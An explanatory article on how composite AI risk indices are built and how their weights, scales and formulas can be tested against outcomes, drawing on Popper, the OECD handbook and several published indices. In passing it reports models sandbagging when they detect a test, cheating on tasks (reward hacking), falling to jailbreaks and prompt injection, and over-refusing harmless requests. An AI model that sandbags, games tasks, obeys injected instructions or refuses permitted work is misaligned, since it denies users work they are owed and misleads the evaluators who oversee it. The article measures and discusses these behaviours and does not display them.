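# How to test a composite AI risk index whose weights are fixed in advance or revised afterwards

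## What a composite risk index claims and what would count as a test

A composite risk index combines several measurements of danger into a single number under a stated rule. Economists and public bodies have long used composite indices to compare countries on matters that no single statistic measures, such as competitiveness or sustainable development. Some AI organisations now use the same method. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a Risk Index that ranks frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the grades that nine AI companies received from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

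The builder of a composite AI risk index has to decide how much weight to give each measurement. The builder can publish the weights before anyone knows what harm the systems will do, or revise them once the harm is on record. Both practices can produce the same formula and scores, but they justify different conclusions when the scores agree with the harm.

### The parts of an index

An *indicator* is a single measured quantity, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes or a count of reported incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, wrote the standard manual for combining indicators, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The OECD has since followed the handbook's steps to build its own composite indicators, with expert groups advising on the variables and weights.

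Indicators come in different units, so the builder first puts them on a common scale, a step called *normalisation*. One method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the comparison from each value and divides the result by the gap between the highest and the lowest, so every indicator runs from 0 to 1. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this method to benchmark results before combining them into a capability score.

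The *aggregation rule* is the formula that does the combining. The most familiar is the weighted sum:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the normalised indicators and w₁ to wₖ are the *weights*, which set how much each indicator nominally counts. Builders usually choose non-negative weights that add up to one. If w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 0.25, a ten-point rise in the first indicator adds five points to the index, and a twenty-point fall in the second cancels that gain. The OECD therefore treats weights in such a formula as trade-offs between indicators, although most people who set them think of them as degrees of importance.

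Published AI scores differ in their weights and in how they combine components. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives half the weight to general capabilities and half to domain-specific ones, then splits each half evenly among its benchmarks. *CORTEX* (2025), a scheme for scoring AI vulnerabilities, gives a weight of 0.35 to a severity term built from likelihood and impact and divides the other 0.65 among five further terms. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) multiplies instead of adding. It combines a safety score s with a capability measure c as a weighted geometric mean, s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, and lets the user choose w. A model with s = 80 and c = 60 would score 80 at w = 0, about 57 at w = 0.5 and 40 at w = 1, so readers need to know w to interpret the score.

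The last term, *outcome*, is the event or harm that is measured separately from the index and compared with it. An index can easily end up including the outcome. The OECD warns that most composites of sustainable development contain some measure of GDP, so an analyst who wants to correlate one with GDP should first remove that component. An AI index has the same problem if it counts incidents among its indicators and its publisher later cites those incidents as confirmation.

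### An invented example

In this invented example, a laboratory tests three models, P, Q and R, for skill at cyberattacks, knowledge useful in making biological weapons, and deception. Each test is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more risk.

| Model | Cyber | Biology | Deception | Index, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Q | 40 | 70 | 50 | 53.3 |
| R | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 |

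With equal weights, each indicator counts for one third, so P scores (80 + 30 + 40) / 3 = 50. Q ranks as the riskiest model, 3.3 points above P.

R ranks last under any non-negative weights that add up to one. P's lead over R is 50w₁ + 5w₂ + 20w₃, which is always at least 5 points, and Q's lead over R is 10w₁ + 45w₂ + 30w₃, which is always at least 10. P and Q each *dominate* R, meaning that each scores at least as high as R on every indicator and higher on at least one. No non-negative weights can rank a unit below one it dominates, and the same is true of any other rule in which a higher indicator never lowers the index.

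P is far ahead on cyber, while Q is far ahead on biology and has a smaller lead on deception. Neither dominates the other, so their order depends on the weights. The OECD regards weights as value judgements, whatever method produces them.

### Three claims that a publisher might be making

A laboratory that publishes the last column of that table could be claiming that the numbers summarise its test results, rank the models by risk, or predict harm. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

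The summary is the most modest claim. Anyone with access to the models can check it by rerunning the tests and redoing the sum. It fails if the arithmetic is wrong, if repeated tests give different scores, or if an indicator's label is broader than what it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes this last issue as content validity, meaning whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the thing measured or only the part that is easy to measure. A "biology" score drawn entirely from virology questions would be open to that criticism. Even an accurate summary loses information, since a model with 50 on all three tests gets the same index as P, which has an 80 in cyber. Later events have no bearing on a summary, so P's cyber score is still 80 even if P takes part in no cyberattack for a year.

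A ranking by risk claims more than a summary of test scores does. The Center for AI Safety averages six tests, which cover usefulness on dual-use biology questions, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), overconfidence on hard academic questions, lying under pressure, strategic deception in text scenarios and harmful conduct in text adventure games. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. The newsletter gives the then newly released Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 33.6 and calls it the safest frontier model. Readers could check from the scores that it has the lowest average, but "safest" is a claim about how the models rank on something beyond the tests. To refute that claim, a critic would need an independent measure of that quality and a pair of models that it ranks in the opposite order. The newsletter names no such measure, so a reader cannot tell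 what observation would lead the Center to withdraw the claim.

The Future of Life Institute's index ranks companies, and a higher score is better. In summer 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production, because they mix technical risk assessment with governance and transparency. The caution is sensible, but it limits the ranking to a claim about company practice rather than harm, so an accident with an Anthropic model would not by itself count against the ranking.

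To turn Q's score of 53.3 into a prediction, someone has to name an outcome and a period and state how index points relate to that outcome, even if only that more points go with more incidents. The score itself is not an amount of harm. The OECD encourages builders of composite indices to look for links of this kind, and expects, for instance, that countries with a better score for their start-up environment will see more new firms enter the market. Its worked example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite. Among OECD countries in 2000, the squared correlation between that index and GDP per capita was 0.47, so a straight line fitted to the data accounts for a little under half of the variation.

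Norway and Korea lay well off the line. The OECD attributes Norway's position to oil revenue and Korea's to its long-standing priority on technology. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the plot, and the handbook sets no limit on how far countries can lie from the line, or how many can do so, before the index counts as having failed. On the next page, the OECD adds that a builder can choose weights to maximise or minimise this kind of correlation.

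### What a testable claim rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper made this difficulty central to his account of science. He called a claim *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls friends who admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler above all for their power to explain practically everything in their fields. He came to see that power as a defect. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that heavy bodies bend light, which was very unlikely on the physics of the day, and Eddington's observations in 1919 could have contradicted it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). Popper concludes that every good theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is (reproduced in Conversational Leadership, *Science as Falsification*).

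Popper described two ways a theory can escape refutation. He thought psychoanalysis was compatible with any human behaviour from the start, and an index resembles this if its publisher names no outcome. Marxism, in his view, had made real predictions, but its followers rescued it with added assumptions when the predictions failed. A publisher does something similar if its index once made a definite prediction and it then adjusts the weights until the index fits the record. Popper's remedy was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

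Popper separated the logic of refutation from its practice, and both matter for a risk index. Logically, one counterexample refutes a universal statement. If a publisher claims that a higher-scoring model always does more harm, a single pair of models in the wrong order is enough to refute it. In practice, observations contain errors, and people have to agree on which ones to accept, much as a jury agrees on a verdict. Most publishers of a risk index would claim only that higher-scoring models tend to do more harm. That claim can survive some exceptions, so someone has to say in advance how many would refute it.

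A composite index that is only meant as a summary does not seem to need to be testable. The OECD says that a composite is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers, and it sees composites as a way to start discussion. Popper also allowed that untestable theories could be enlightening. This argument is much weaker for an index with "risk" in its name, because most readers will take that word to be about what may happen.

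### Agreeing with other measures, and predicting an outcome

Builders who have no outcome data often compare their index with other measures instead. AI researchers describe the possible kinds of evidence with standard terms borrowed from psychology. Convergent evidence is correlation with measures of related things, and discriminant evidence is the absence of correlation with measures of unrelated things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines fifty-six AI benchmarks for both kinds of evidence. A score has predictive validity, as *Measurement Without Validity* defines it, if it predicts performance in real deployment.

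Papers use the term "criterion validity" differently. *Measurement Without Validity* uses it only for correlation with an external criterion, while *Measuring what Matters* (2025) groups it with convergent and discriminant validity, as correlation with tests for similar phenomena. A publisher who reports good criterion validity may therefore have compared the index with events or only with another test.

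In the invented example, suppose that a second laboratory writes its own cyber, biology and deception tests and gets the same order, Q, P, R. This convergent evidence makes it less likely that the first laboratory's questions were odd. But both laboratories may have tested the models without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. If Q's safeguards are much stronger than P's, P could still do more harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of its target.

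Agreement is also easy to find among AI capability tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Newer models do better at nearly everything, so an index made of dangerous-capability tests would probably agree with many benchmarks unrelated to danger. The twelve benchmarks include no tests of deception or refusal, which may not follow this pattern.

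Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis, so a near miss counted as a failure. One hypothesis required that adjusting for release date lower the main factor's share of common variance by at least fifteen percentage points, and the share fell by 14.9. The plan did not specify which statistical method should decide whether several factors predict a held-out economic benchmark (one that stands in for paid professional work) better than a single general index does. Several factors predicted it modestly better with the linear methods, which fitted best, but the single index did better with tree-based methods. Zhu places external economic impact outside the study's scope, and the factors were used to predict another benchmark score, so even the successful prediction is, in this report's terms, agreement among measures.

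### What the invented index forbids

Suppose now that the laboratory publishes its equal weights today and predicts that harm per million hours of use over the next year will follow the order of the index. Ignoring ties, three models can finish in six orders, and only one of them, Q, P, R, matches the prediction. Success would be weak evidence, since a random guess has a one in six chance of being right. But the prediction could fail, and anyone with the harm figures could tell if it did.

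Suppose next that the year ends with P in first place, Q second and R last. A laboratory that must keep its published weights was wrong about P and Q, but one that may revise them can say that cyber skill should have counted for more and publish an index that fits the result. Which outcomes would contradict the index if its weights are fixed, and which would still contradict it if the laboratory may change them later?

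## Choosing indicators, scales and a formula

Fixed weights can be tested against outcomes only if the publisher has also fixed the rest of the index. Before setting any weight, the publisher has to decide what to track, which tests to run, how to put the results on one scale and how to combine them. Any of these decisions can change which model ranks as the riskiest, so a publisher who hasn't fixed all of them can change the ranking later without changing a weight.

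Five published indices use quite different indicators, scales and formulas. Two have already come up, the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index and the Systemic Risk Index that the research group EuroSafeAI describes in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The others are Concordia AI's Risk Index, which covers models from fifteen developers; the Safety Index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026; and the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools, from the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank.

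### Deciding what to track

EuroSafeAI took its categories from European regulation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess that risk, but does not specify which technical tests count as evidence. The EU's code of practice for such models prioritises four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* explains how the team mapped public benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to the four categories. The team kept 19 benchmarks with 1,188 test items, and acknowledges that reasonable experts may disagree about which benchmarks provide the strongest evidence.

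Concordia AI also tracks four domains, but it separates chemical from biological risk and leaves manipulation out. Leaving manipulation out of EuroSafeAI's dashboard would change the scores of its nine providers but not their order. Manipulation is the weakest category for seven of them. Without it, Anthropic's overall score would rise from 73.5 to about 78, and xAI's lead over Z.ai would grow from 0.3 points to 2.6.

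Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) deliberately takes a narrower scope, limiting the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but a high score doesn't show how a model behaves in the disputed areas.

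The risk categories in this index come from a taxonomy that NVIDIA and Microsoft developed, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports. Their involvement is reasonable, because companies that build models know a good deal about how models fail. But NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so a company with an interest in the rankings helped define the risks.

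The RAND and CLTR index rates specialised AI tools, such as those that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that a search across eight categories found 1,131 tools, of which 57 reached the final assessment. Nearly one in four of those 57 received the highest rating. Because the 57 were a shortlist of state-of-the-art tools, this proportion is not an estimate of the share of all AI biology tools that are dangerous.

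### Choosing the tests

A category such as cyber offence still needs a test, and different tests can show different amounts of progress. Concordia AI's first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked the best score on several cyber benchmarks over a year. The best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of knowledge useful in cyberattacks, from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, and from 25 to 40 on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. An index based on the vulnerability test would have risen by almost twice as many points as one based on the knowledge test. The CyBench score gained the fewest points but grew by 60% from its starting level, compared with 28% for the knowledge test.

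The Center for AI Safety's index uses six tests, of which one covers biology and none covers hacking skill. Two of the six, Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm, record how a model behaves in text-based games, so games account for a third of the index. A reader who sees the words "Risk Index" would probably not guess this, though one might defend the choice by arguing that games reveal how a model acts when it has a goal.

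Tests with different names can also measure much the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues warn that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. They analysed eight benchmarks across 192 language models and found three underlying factors, including how strictly a model refuses requests and how truthful it is. If five tests in an eight-test index all measured strictness of refusal, a plain average would give that trait five eighths of the weight, even if the builder believed that eight separate risks counted equally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that models may sandbag, or perform below their ability when they detect a test.

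Public benchmark questions may be in a model's training data, so EuroSafeAI runs each item as published but leaves that result out of the score. It counts only altered versions of the item. Four change the wording, register or framing of the prompt, or the follow-up, and one places the request in a longer scenario set in a simulated workplace or other setting. A second AI model writes many of these versions. When a human rater checked 96 of them, 83% still tested the original harm. For manipulation, only 16 out of 24 did, so a fair share of the manipulation score may come from questions that no longer test manipulation.

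Builders also have to decide whether to test a model with or without its safeguards. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models (those that anyone can download) locally, without separate safety filters. It aims to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and such an attacker can run a downloaded model without filters. The score would probably overstate the risk for a company that places its own filter in front of an open-weight model.

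For biological tools, CLTR recommended against relying on direct tests at all. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue that assessing risk from published literature and discussions with stakeholders is an effective and feasible alternative. Such an assessment makes it possible to compare tools that do quite different jobs. However, another team reading the same literature may reach a different rating, whereas a second laboratory can rerun a benchmark.

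### Putting the results on one scale

After collecting the results, the builder has to make them comparable. Under min-max scaling, every score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a fourth invented model, T, to the three from the first example shows how the scores can change. The last two columns show the equally weighted average of the min-max scores, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Cyber | Biology | Deception | Index before T | Index after T |
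|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 30 | 40 | 59.3 | 44.4 |
| Q | 40 | 70 | 50 | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| R | 30 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 50 | 100 | 95 | – | 80.0 |

Before T is added, Q ranks well above P. Afterwards, P ranks above Q, although neither model has changed and the weights are the same. The order reverses because T widens the range of scores in biology and deception. With weight w, one extra point on a test adds 100 × w / (highest − lowest) to the index. Biology scores used to run from 25 to 70, so a biology point added 100 × ⅓ / 45, or 0.74 index points. T widens that range from 45 to 75 points, so a biology point now adds 0.44. A deception point adds 0.44 instead of 1.11, while a cyber point still adds 0.67 because T's cyber score lies inside the existing range. Q loses most because its advantages are in biology and deception.

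This affects tests of the index. If the publisher predicted in January that Q would do more harm than P, and T came out in March, it could cite either ranking in December and claim to have used the same method throughout. A publisher can prevent this by announcing the two ends of each scale along with the weights and keeping those ends fixed when new models arrive.

Many benchmarks report percentages, so 0 and 100 are natural ends for the scale. EuroSafeAI uses them and calls its grades absolute, since a model's score does not depend on the other models on the dashboard. Fixed ends have a drawback too, because they limit how far scores can rise. The best score on the vulnerability test is 91.7, so later models can gain fewer than nine points, however much more dangerous they become. The builder then needs a harder test, and its scores will not be comparable with the earlier ones.

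Some scales turn judgements into numbers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives companies US-style letter grades and converts them to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The conversion treats the step from F to D as equal to the step from B to A, and the average depends on the size of these steps. They may be equal, but an assessor who awards a D has only judged it to be better than an F and worse than a C.

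A scale can also shift because its reference point does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a rating for jailbreaks in cyber offence. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak could fall from a two to a zero. This works for an engineer deciding what to fix this week, but it makes 2026 and 2028 hard to compare, because the average score could stay steady while what attackers can do increases greatly.

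### Combining the results

In a plain average, a low score on one test offsets a high score on another, so the Center for AI Safety's six-test average of 33.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 could include two scores of 100 if the other four were close to zero.

Even a plain average requires choosing what to average. *A Safety Report*, from Fudan University and other institutions, gives GPT-5.2 a macro-average safe rate of 91.59%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 88.06%. A macro-average is the average of the benchmark scores, so a short benchmark counts as much as a long one. If a model scored 90 on a benchmark with 900 questions and 40 on one with 100 questions, its macro-average would be 65, while pooling all the questions would give 85. EuroSafeAI pools the items within each category but caps how many each benchmark can contribute, so that the largest do not dominate.

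The main alternative to a sum is the geometric mean, which multiplies k scores together and takes the kth root. Low scores reduce it more than they reduce a plain average, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. In an index where high scores are good, such as an index of development, this stops strength in one area from fully making up for weakness in another. In a risk index where high scores are bad, the geometric mean lets a good result on one test offset a dangerous result on another more than a sum would, because the good results are the low scores.

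The original three models show the difference. For the third row, each safety score is 100 minus the risk score. The geometric mean of the safety scores is then subtracted from 100 to return to the risk scale.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50 | 53.3 | 25 | Q |
| Geometric mean of the risk scores | 45.8 | 51.9 | 24.7 | Q |
| Geometric mean of the safety scores, turned back into risk | 56.2 | 55.2 | 25.1 | P |
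| Maximum | 80 | 70 | 30 | P |

A plain average gives the same ranking whether high scores mean risk or safety. With a geometric mean, the direction of the scale can decide the ranking, because P's cyber score of 80 becomes a safety score of 20, and that low score pulls down the product. The maximum depends only on the worst result, so safety elsewhere cannot offset it.

The right formula depends on how the harm happens. If an attack needs both a capable model and a weak safeguard, multiplying the two risk scores makes sense, because the attack is impossible if either risk is zero. If any one dangerous ability is enough for a disaster, taking the maximum score is more accurate. Adding the scores suits separate harms that add up, provided that a point on each test represents the same amount of harm, though benchmark scores alone give little reason to think it does.

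EuroSafeAI's formula, s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, multiplies a measure of good behaviour (s) by a measure of lack of capability (100 − c), so a higher score means a safer model. Suppose one model behaves very well and is very capable (s = 95, c = 90), while another behaves badly and is fairly weak (s = 50, c = 40). At w = 0.5, their safety scores are 31 and 55, so the capable, well-behaved model comes out as riskier. If the formula instead combines capability with bad behaviour, as √(c × (100 − s)), their risk scores are 21 and 45, and the order reverses. EuroSafeAI's version in effect treats capability as a danger that good behaviour cannot cancel. A cautious reader might prefer that because behaviour tests miss things, but the choice of formula affects the result as much as w does.

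Readers choose w themselves, so the dashboard has no single ranking that events could contradict. The scores also depend on another publisher, because c comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite whose makers revise it from time to time.

EuroSafeAI also lets readers choose between an average and a worst-case score. In the worst-case view, each test item gets its lowest score across the altered prompts and the scenario. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, 72.4 and 72.35, but worst-case scores of 35.8 and 50.3. GLM 5.2 leads Grok 4.5 by 2.3 points on the average but trails it by 1.3 in the worst case. The worst-case score is useful to readers worried about a persistent attacker, who needs only one wording that works.

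Under worst-case scoring, adding another altered version of an item can lower its score but never raise it. A model that answers safely 95% of the time under each condition, with independent failures, would score about 77 with five conditions and 60 with ten. A faulty version can also determine the result. If a rewritten prompt has drifted away from the original harm and the model scores badly on it, that becomes the item's score. The worst case is also taken only within each item. EuroSafeAI averages the items and then the four categories to get an overall score, so Anthropic's 85.7 on CBRN still offsets its 59.8 on manipulation.

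For each domain, Concordia AI reports the highest Risk Index that any model has reached so far. Over the year before its first report, this maximum rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. A running maximum can never fall, even if every new model is safer than the last. The rises mean that some model set a new record in each domain, but they don't show that the typical model became riskier. Scores in several model families fell after an early peak.

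A formula can also mix rules. The Frontier Model Forum grades a jailbreak from zero to three on each of capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, and adds up the grades, but capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Without the ceiling, a useless jailbreak that anyone could find and deploy would score at least six out of twelve. The Forum is still taking comments on this first version and advises against relying on it yet.

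A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything, so for its safety index Artificial Analysis tests models on both harmful and harmless requests of the same type. The score is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusal. Artificial Analysis uses its own versions of four public evaluations, plus one of its own that tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

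One of the four, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), pairs each of its 1,010 adversarial prompts with a benign version and scores risk and over-refusal separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low average risk score of 14.1 out of 100 but the highest over-refusal score, 21.8. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 for risk and 5.2 for over-refusal. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, 78, but almost never refused a benign request, with an over-refusal score of 0.06.

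Putting "more weight on refusal" does not settle how models rank when those two columns are combined. Subtracting each score from 100 makes higher scores better, and the results can then be combined in a weighted average. With two thirds of the weight on safety, o1 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 83.8 to 83.3. With three quarters, Claude leads by 84.0 to 82.4. A builder could defend either weighting, since both favour safety. The type of mean also matters. A model that refused every request would score 67 under the two-thirds arithmetic mean, but zero under any geometric mean that gave compliance some weight.

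### Publishing the results separately

All of these difficulties come from combining several results into one number, which some publishers avoid. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks, and its home page shows each result in its own unit, with no overall score. It reports chemical and biological misuse as the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards, and reward hacking as the share of runs in which a model cheats to complete a task. Someone could look for these quantities when a model is in use, whereas half a point of composite risk is hard to picture.

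The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also presents its results by domain. It reports that models complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023. A reader can check and dispute that figure by running the tasks, without first accepting anyone's weights.

Separate results also show where the models' ranking changes from one test to another. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate on the tracker, 0.8%, while Gemini 4 Argon was among the models that best resisted prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads), with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time. Which model ranked first overall would depend on the weight given to each test.

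Ranking two models requires no weights when one does better on every indicator. In Gray Swan's reports from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra has lower rates than GPT-6.2 Sol on chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking, and Sol has lower rates than Gemini 4 Neon on all three. Concordia AI applies a similar idea in its Risk Pareto Frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most models in this set are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Concordia AI can identify the set from capability and safety scores without a rule for combining them.

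Gray Swan lists 16 evaluation results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for Sol and eight for Neon. Averaging whatever is available would compare models on different tests, and a developer's position could improve because nobody had tested its model on a difficult one. A composite has to fill in the missing results or leave models out.

However, a buyer or a regulator usually has to make one decision, and 17 separate scores do not settle it. As more tests are added, it also becomes rarer for one model to beat another on all of them. If 17 tests were unrelated, the chance that one of two models would beat the other on every test would be about 1 in 65,000. Real safety tests correlate, so this happens more often, but many pairs will remain unresolved, and readers will then apply their own weights without writing them down. Publishing scores separately also doesn't remove aggregation entirely, since Gray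 Swan's reward-hacking figure is the mean of 25 scenarios.

Separate scores are also easy to cite selectively once harm has occurred. If 17 independent tests were all unrelated to an outcome, and each had a 5% chance of appearing related to it by luck, there would be a 58% chance that at least one appeared related. A publisher who could choose which score to highlight afterwards would have as much freedom as one who could change the weights. Publishing the scores separately therefore helps only if the publisher says in advance which test should be related to which outcome.

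### What each index is meant to predict

The five composites differ in their construction and in what their publishers want them for.

| Index | What it rates | Evidence | Formula | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, Risk Index | Frontier models | Six tests of risky behaviour | Plain average, 0–100, lower is safer | Compare models on high-risk behaviours |
| Concordia AI, Risk Index | Models from 15 developers | Capability and safety benchmarks in four domains | Capability and safety scores combined within each domain | Give policymakers and developers systematic data |
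| Artificial Analysis, Safety Index | Proprietary and open-weight models | Five evaluations with harmful and harmless requests | Mean of refusal and compliance rates, weighted towards refusal | Help users choose models |
| RAND and CLTR, Global Risk Index | 57 biological tools | Misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability | Composite score, sorted into three bands | Pick out tools for deeper assessment |
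| EuroSafeAI, Systemic Risk Index | 18 models and their providers | 19 benchmarks in altered form | s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, with w set by the reader | Make the evidence behind ratings easier to inspect |

None of these purposes specifies an event, a period and an expected relation between the score and the event. EuroSafeAI acknowledges this and describes its dashboard as a summary of the available evidence. It is less clear that readers see it that way. In a survey of 21 people who had explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

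Concordia AI comes closer to making a prediction when it describes honesty as an early warning indicator for loss of control. To test that claim, someone would have to specify what kind of incident would count as loss of control and how soon after a fall in honesty it should appear. Artificial Analysis could make a more immediate prediction, for instance that models with higher scores will produce fewer harmful answers in ordinary use, since that is presumably what a buyer hopes to learn from the index.

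The RAND and CLTR index may be the easiest of the five to test, because its purpose implies an outcome that can be measured without anyone being harmed. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were Red, indicating high concern, and 15 were Amber, calling for case-by-case follow-up. If the labels are right, closer examination should find more dangerous capability in the Red tools than in the Amber ones, and the least in the remaining 29. An evaluator could examine a random sample from each group without knowing the colours and compare the findings.

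An outside evaluator would struggle to do this. Zakaria's slides list the parts of the assessment but not the rule that combines them into a composite score. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues add in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. Withholding the names is reasonable, because a public list of the most dangerous tools would help the people the index is meant to guard against. RAND plans to offer detailed assessments from its new observatory only to trusted government audiences. Those audiences could run the comparison if they received the colours with the rule and cut-offs that produced them.

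## Setting the weights and finding out how much they matter

After choosing the indicators, scales and formula, the builder has to set the weights. They can weight every indicator equally, ask experts, derive the weights from how the indicators vary together, or fit them to past harm. This choice matters a great deal for some indices and hardly at all for others, and the builder can test this before publishing.

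### Four sources of weights

Equal weights are easy to explain and leave the builder little room to favour one developer. But the builder still has to decide what to count equally. In an index with three cyber tests and one biology test, biology gets a quarter of the weight if the tests count equally and half if the domains do.

Experts can set weights for harms that have never happened. There is no record of pandemics caused with the help of AI, so nobody can estimate from past events how much a biology score should count. Experts can at least reason about how bad such a pandemic would be and what skills someone would need to cause it. But experts disagree, and few publishers explain why a weight is 0.15 rather than 0.10.

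Builders who don't want to rely on opinion can use the statistical structure of the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum that varies most across the AI models. Item response models work with individual test questions. In a common version, an AI model with ability θ passes a question with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones. The estimate of θ depends on the sum of the a values of the questions passed, so these values act as weights. Epoch AI uses an item response model from this family for its Capabilities Index.

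These methods handle overlapping tests well, and item response models can also handle missing results. But they measure what the indicators have in common, which may have little to do with harm. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.9 and a third correlates with neither. The first principal component splits its weight between the two similar tests and gives the third none. If the third test measures willingness to deceive, the index leaves out deception because no other test correlates with that one. Similarly, a question that every model fails does not help to separate the models, even if passing it would be a sign of great danger.

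Only fitted weights draw directly on evidence of harm. The builder records the indicators and outcome for each of a set of past cases, then chooses the weights that best predict the outcomes. *STARS* (2026) similarly learns a risk score for the use of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that AI agents can load. It judges the score by how well it ranks cases and by its calibration. A calibrated score of 0.2 means that harm follows in about 20% of such cases. Fitting needs many recorded outcomes, because with only a few, the weights will partly reflect chance patterns in those cases.

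### Weights as values and weights as predictions

A single weight can combine a moral judgement about how bad each kind of harm is with a factual claim about how much of that harm one more point on the indicator brings. To get the weight, the builder multiplies the two for each kind of harm and adds up the products.

Suppose a publisher believes each extra cyber point is associated with 0.2 additional stolen accounts per million hours of use, and each extra deception point with 0.05 additional serious frauds. It regards a serious fraud as six times as bad as a stolen account. Measured in stolen accounts, a cyber point then represents 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of harm and a deception point 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

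A year later, the records show only 0.02 frauds per deception point. The publisher's factual estimate was wrong, and correcting it changes the weights to about 0.63 for cyber and 0.37 for deception. People can also argue about whether a fraud is three times as bad as a stolen account, but no record could settle that.

If a publisher prints only the weights 0.4 and 0.6, readers can't tell these two parts apart. When the fraud estimate turns out to be wrong, the publisher can keep the same weights by announcing that it now considers a fraud fifteen times as bad. To prevent this, the publisher can print the estimates and severity ratings separately, and keep the ratings fixed while others check the estimates. The OECD's view that weights are value judgements is therefore right about severity, but the rest of a weight can be a prediction.

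Part of a weight can sometimes be counted from logs, such as how often an agent uses each of its skills. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) estimates the chance p that each skill causes a violation, and combines these chances as 1 − ∏(1 − p). This result approaches 1 as skills accumulate, even if each skill is fairly safe, so a second version weights each skill by how often the agent uses it. If an agent uses a skill with p = 0.01 ninety times and one with p = 0.2 ten times, the risk is 21% without the usage weights and 3% with them. The usage counts are facts, but the choice of formula changes what the result means. The 21% is the chance that at least one of the skills causes a violation, while the 3% is closer to an average over uses.

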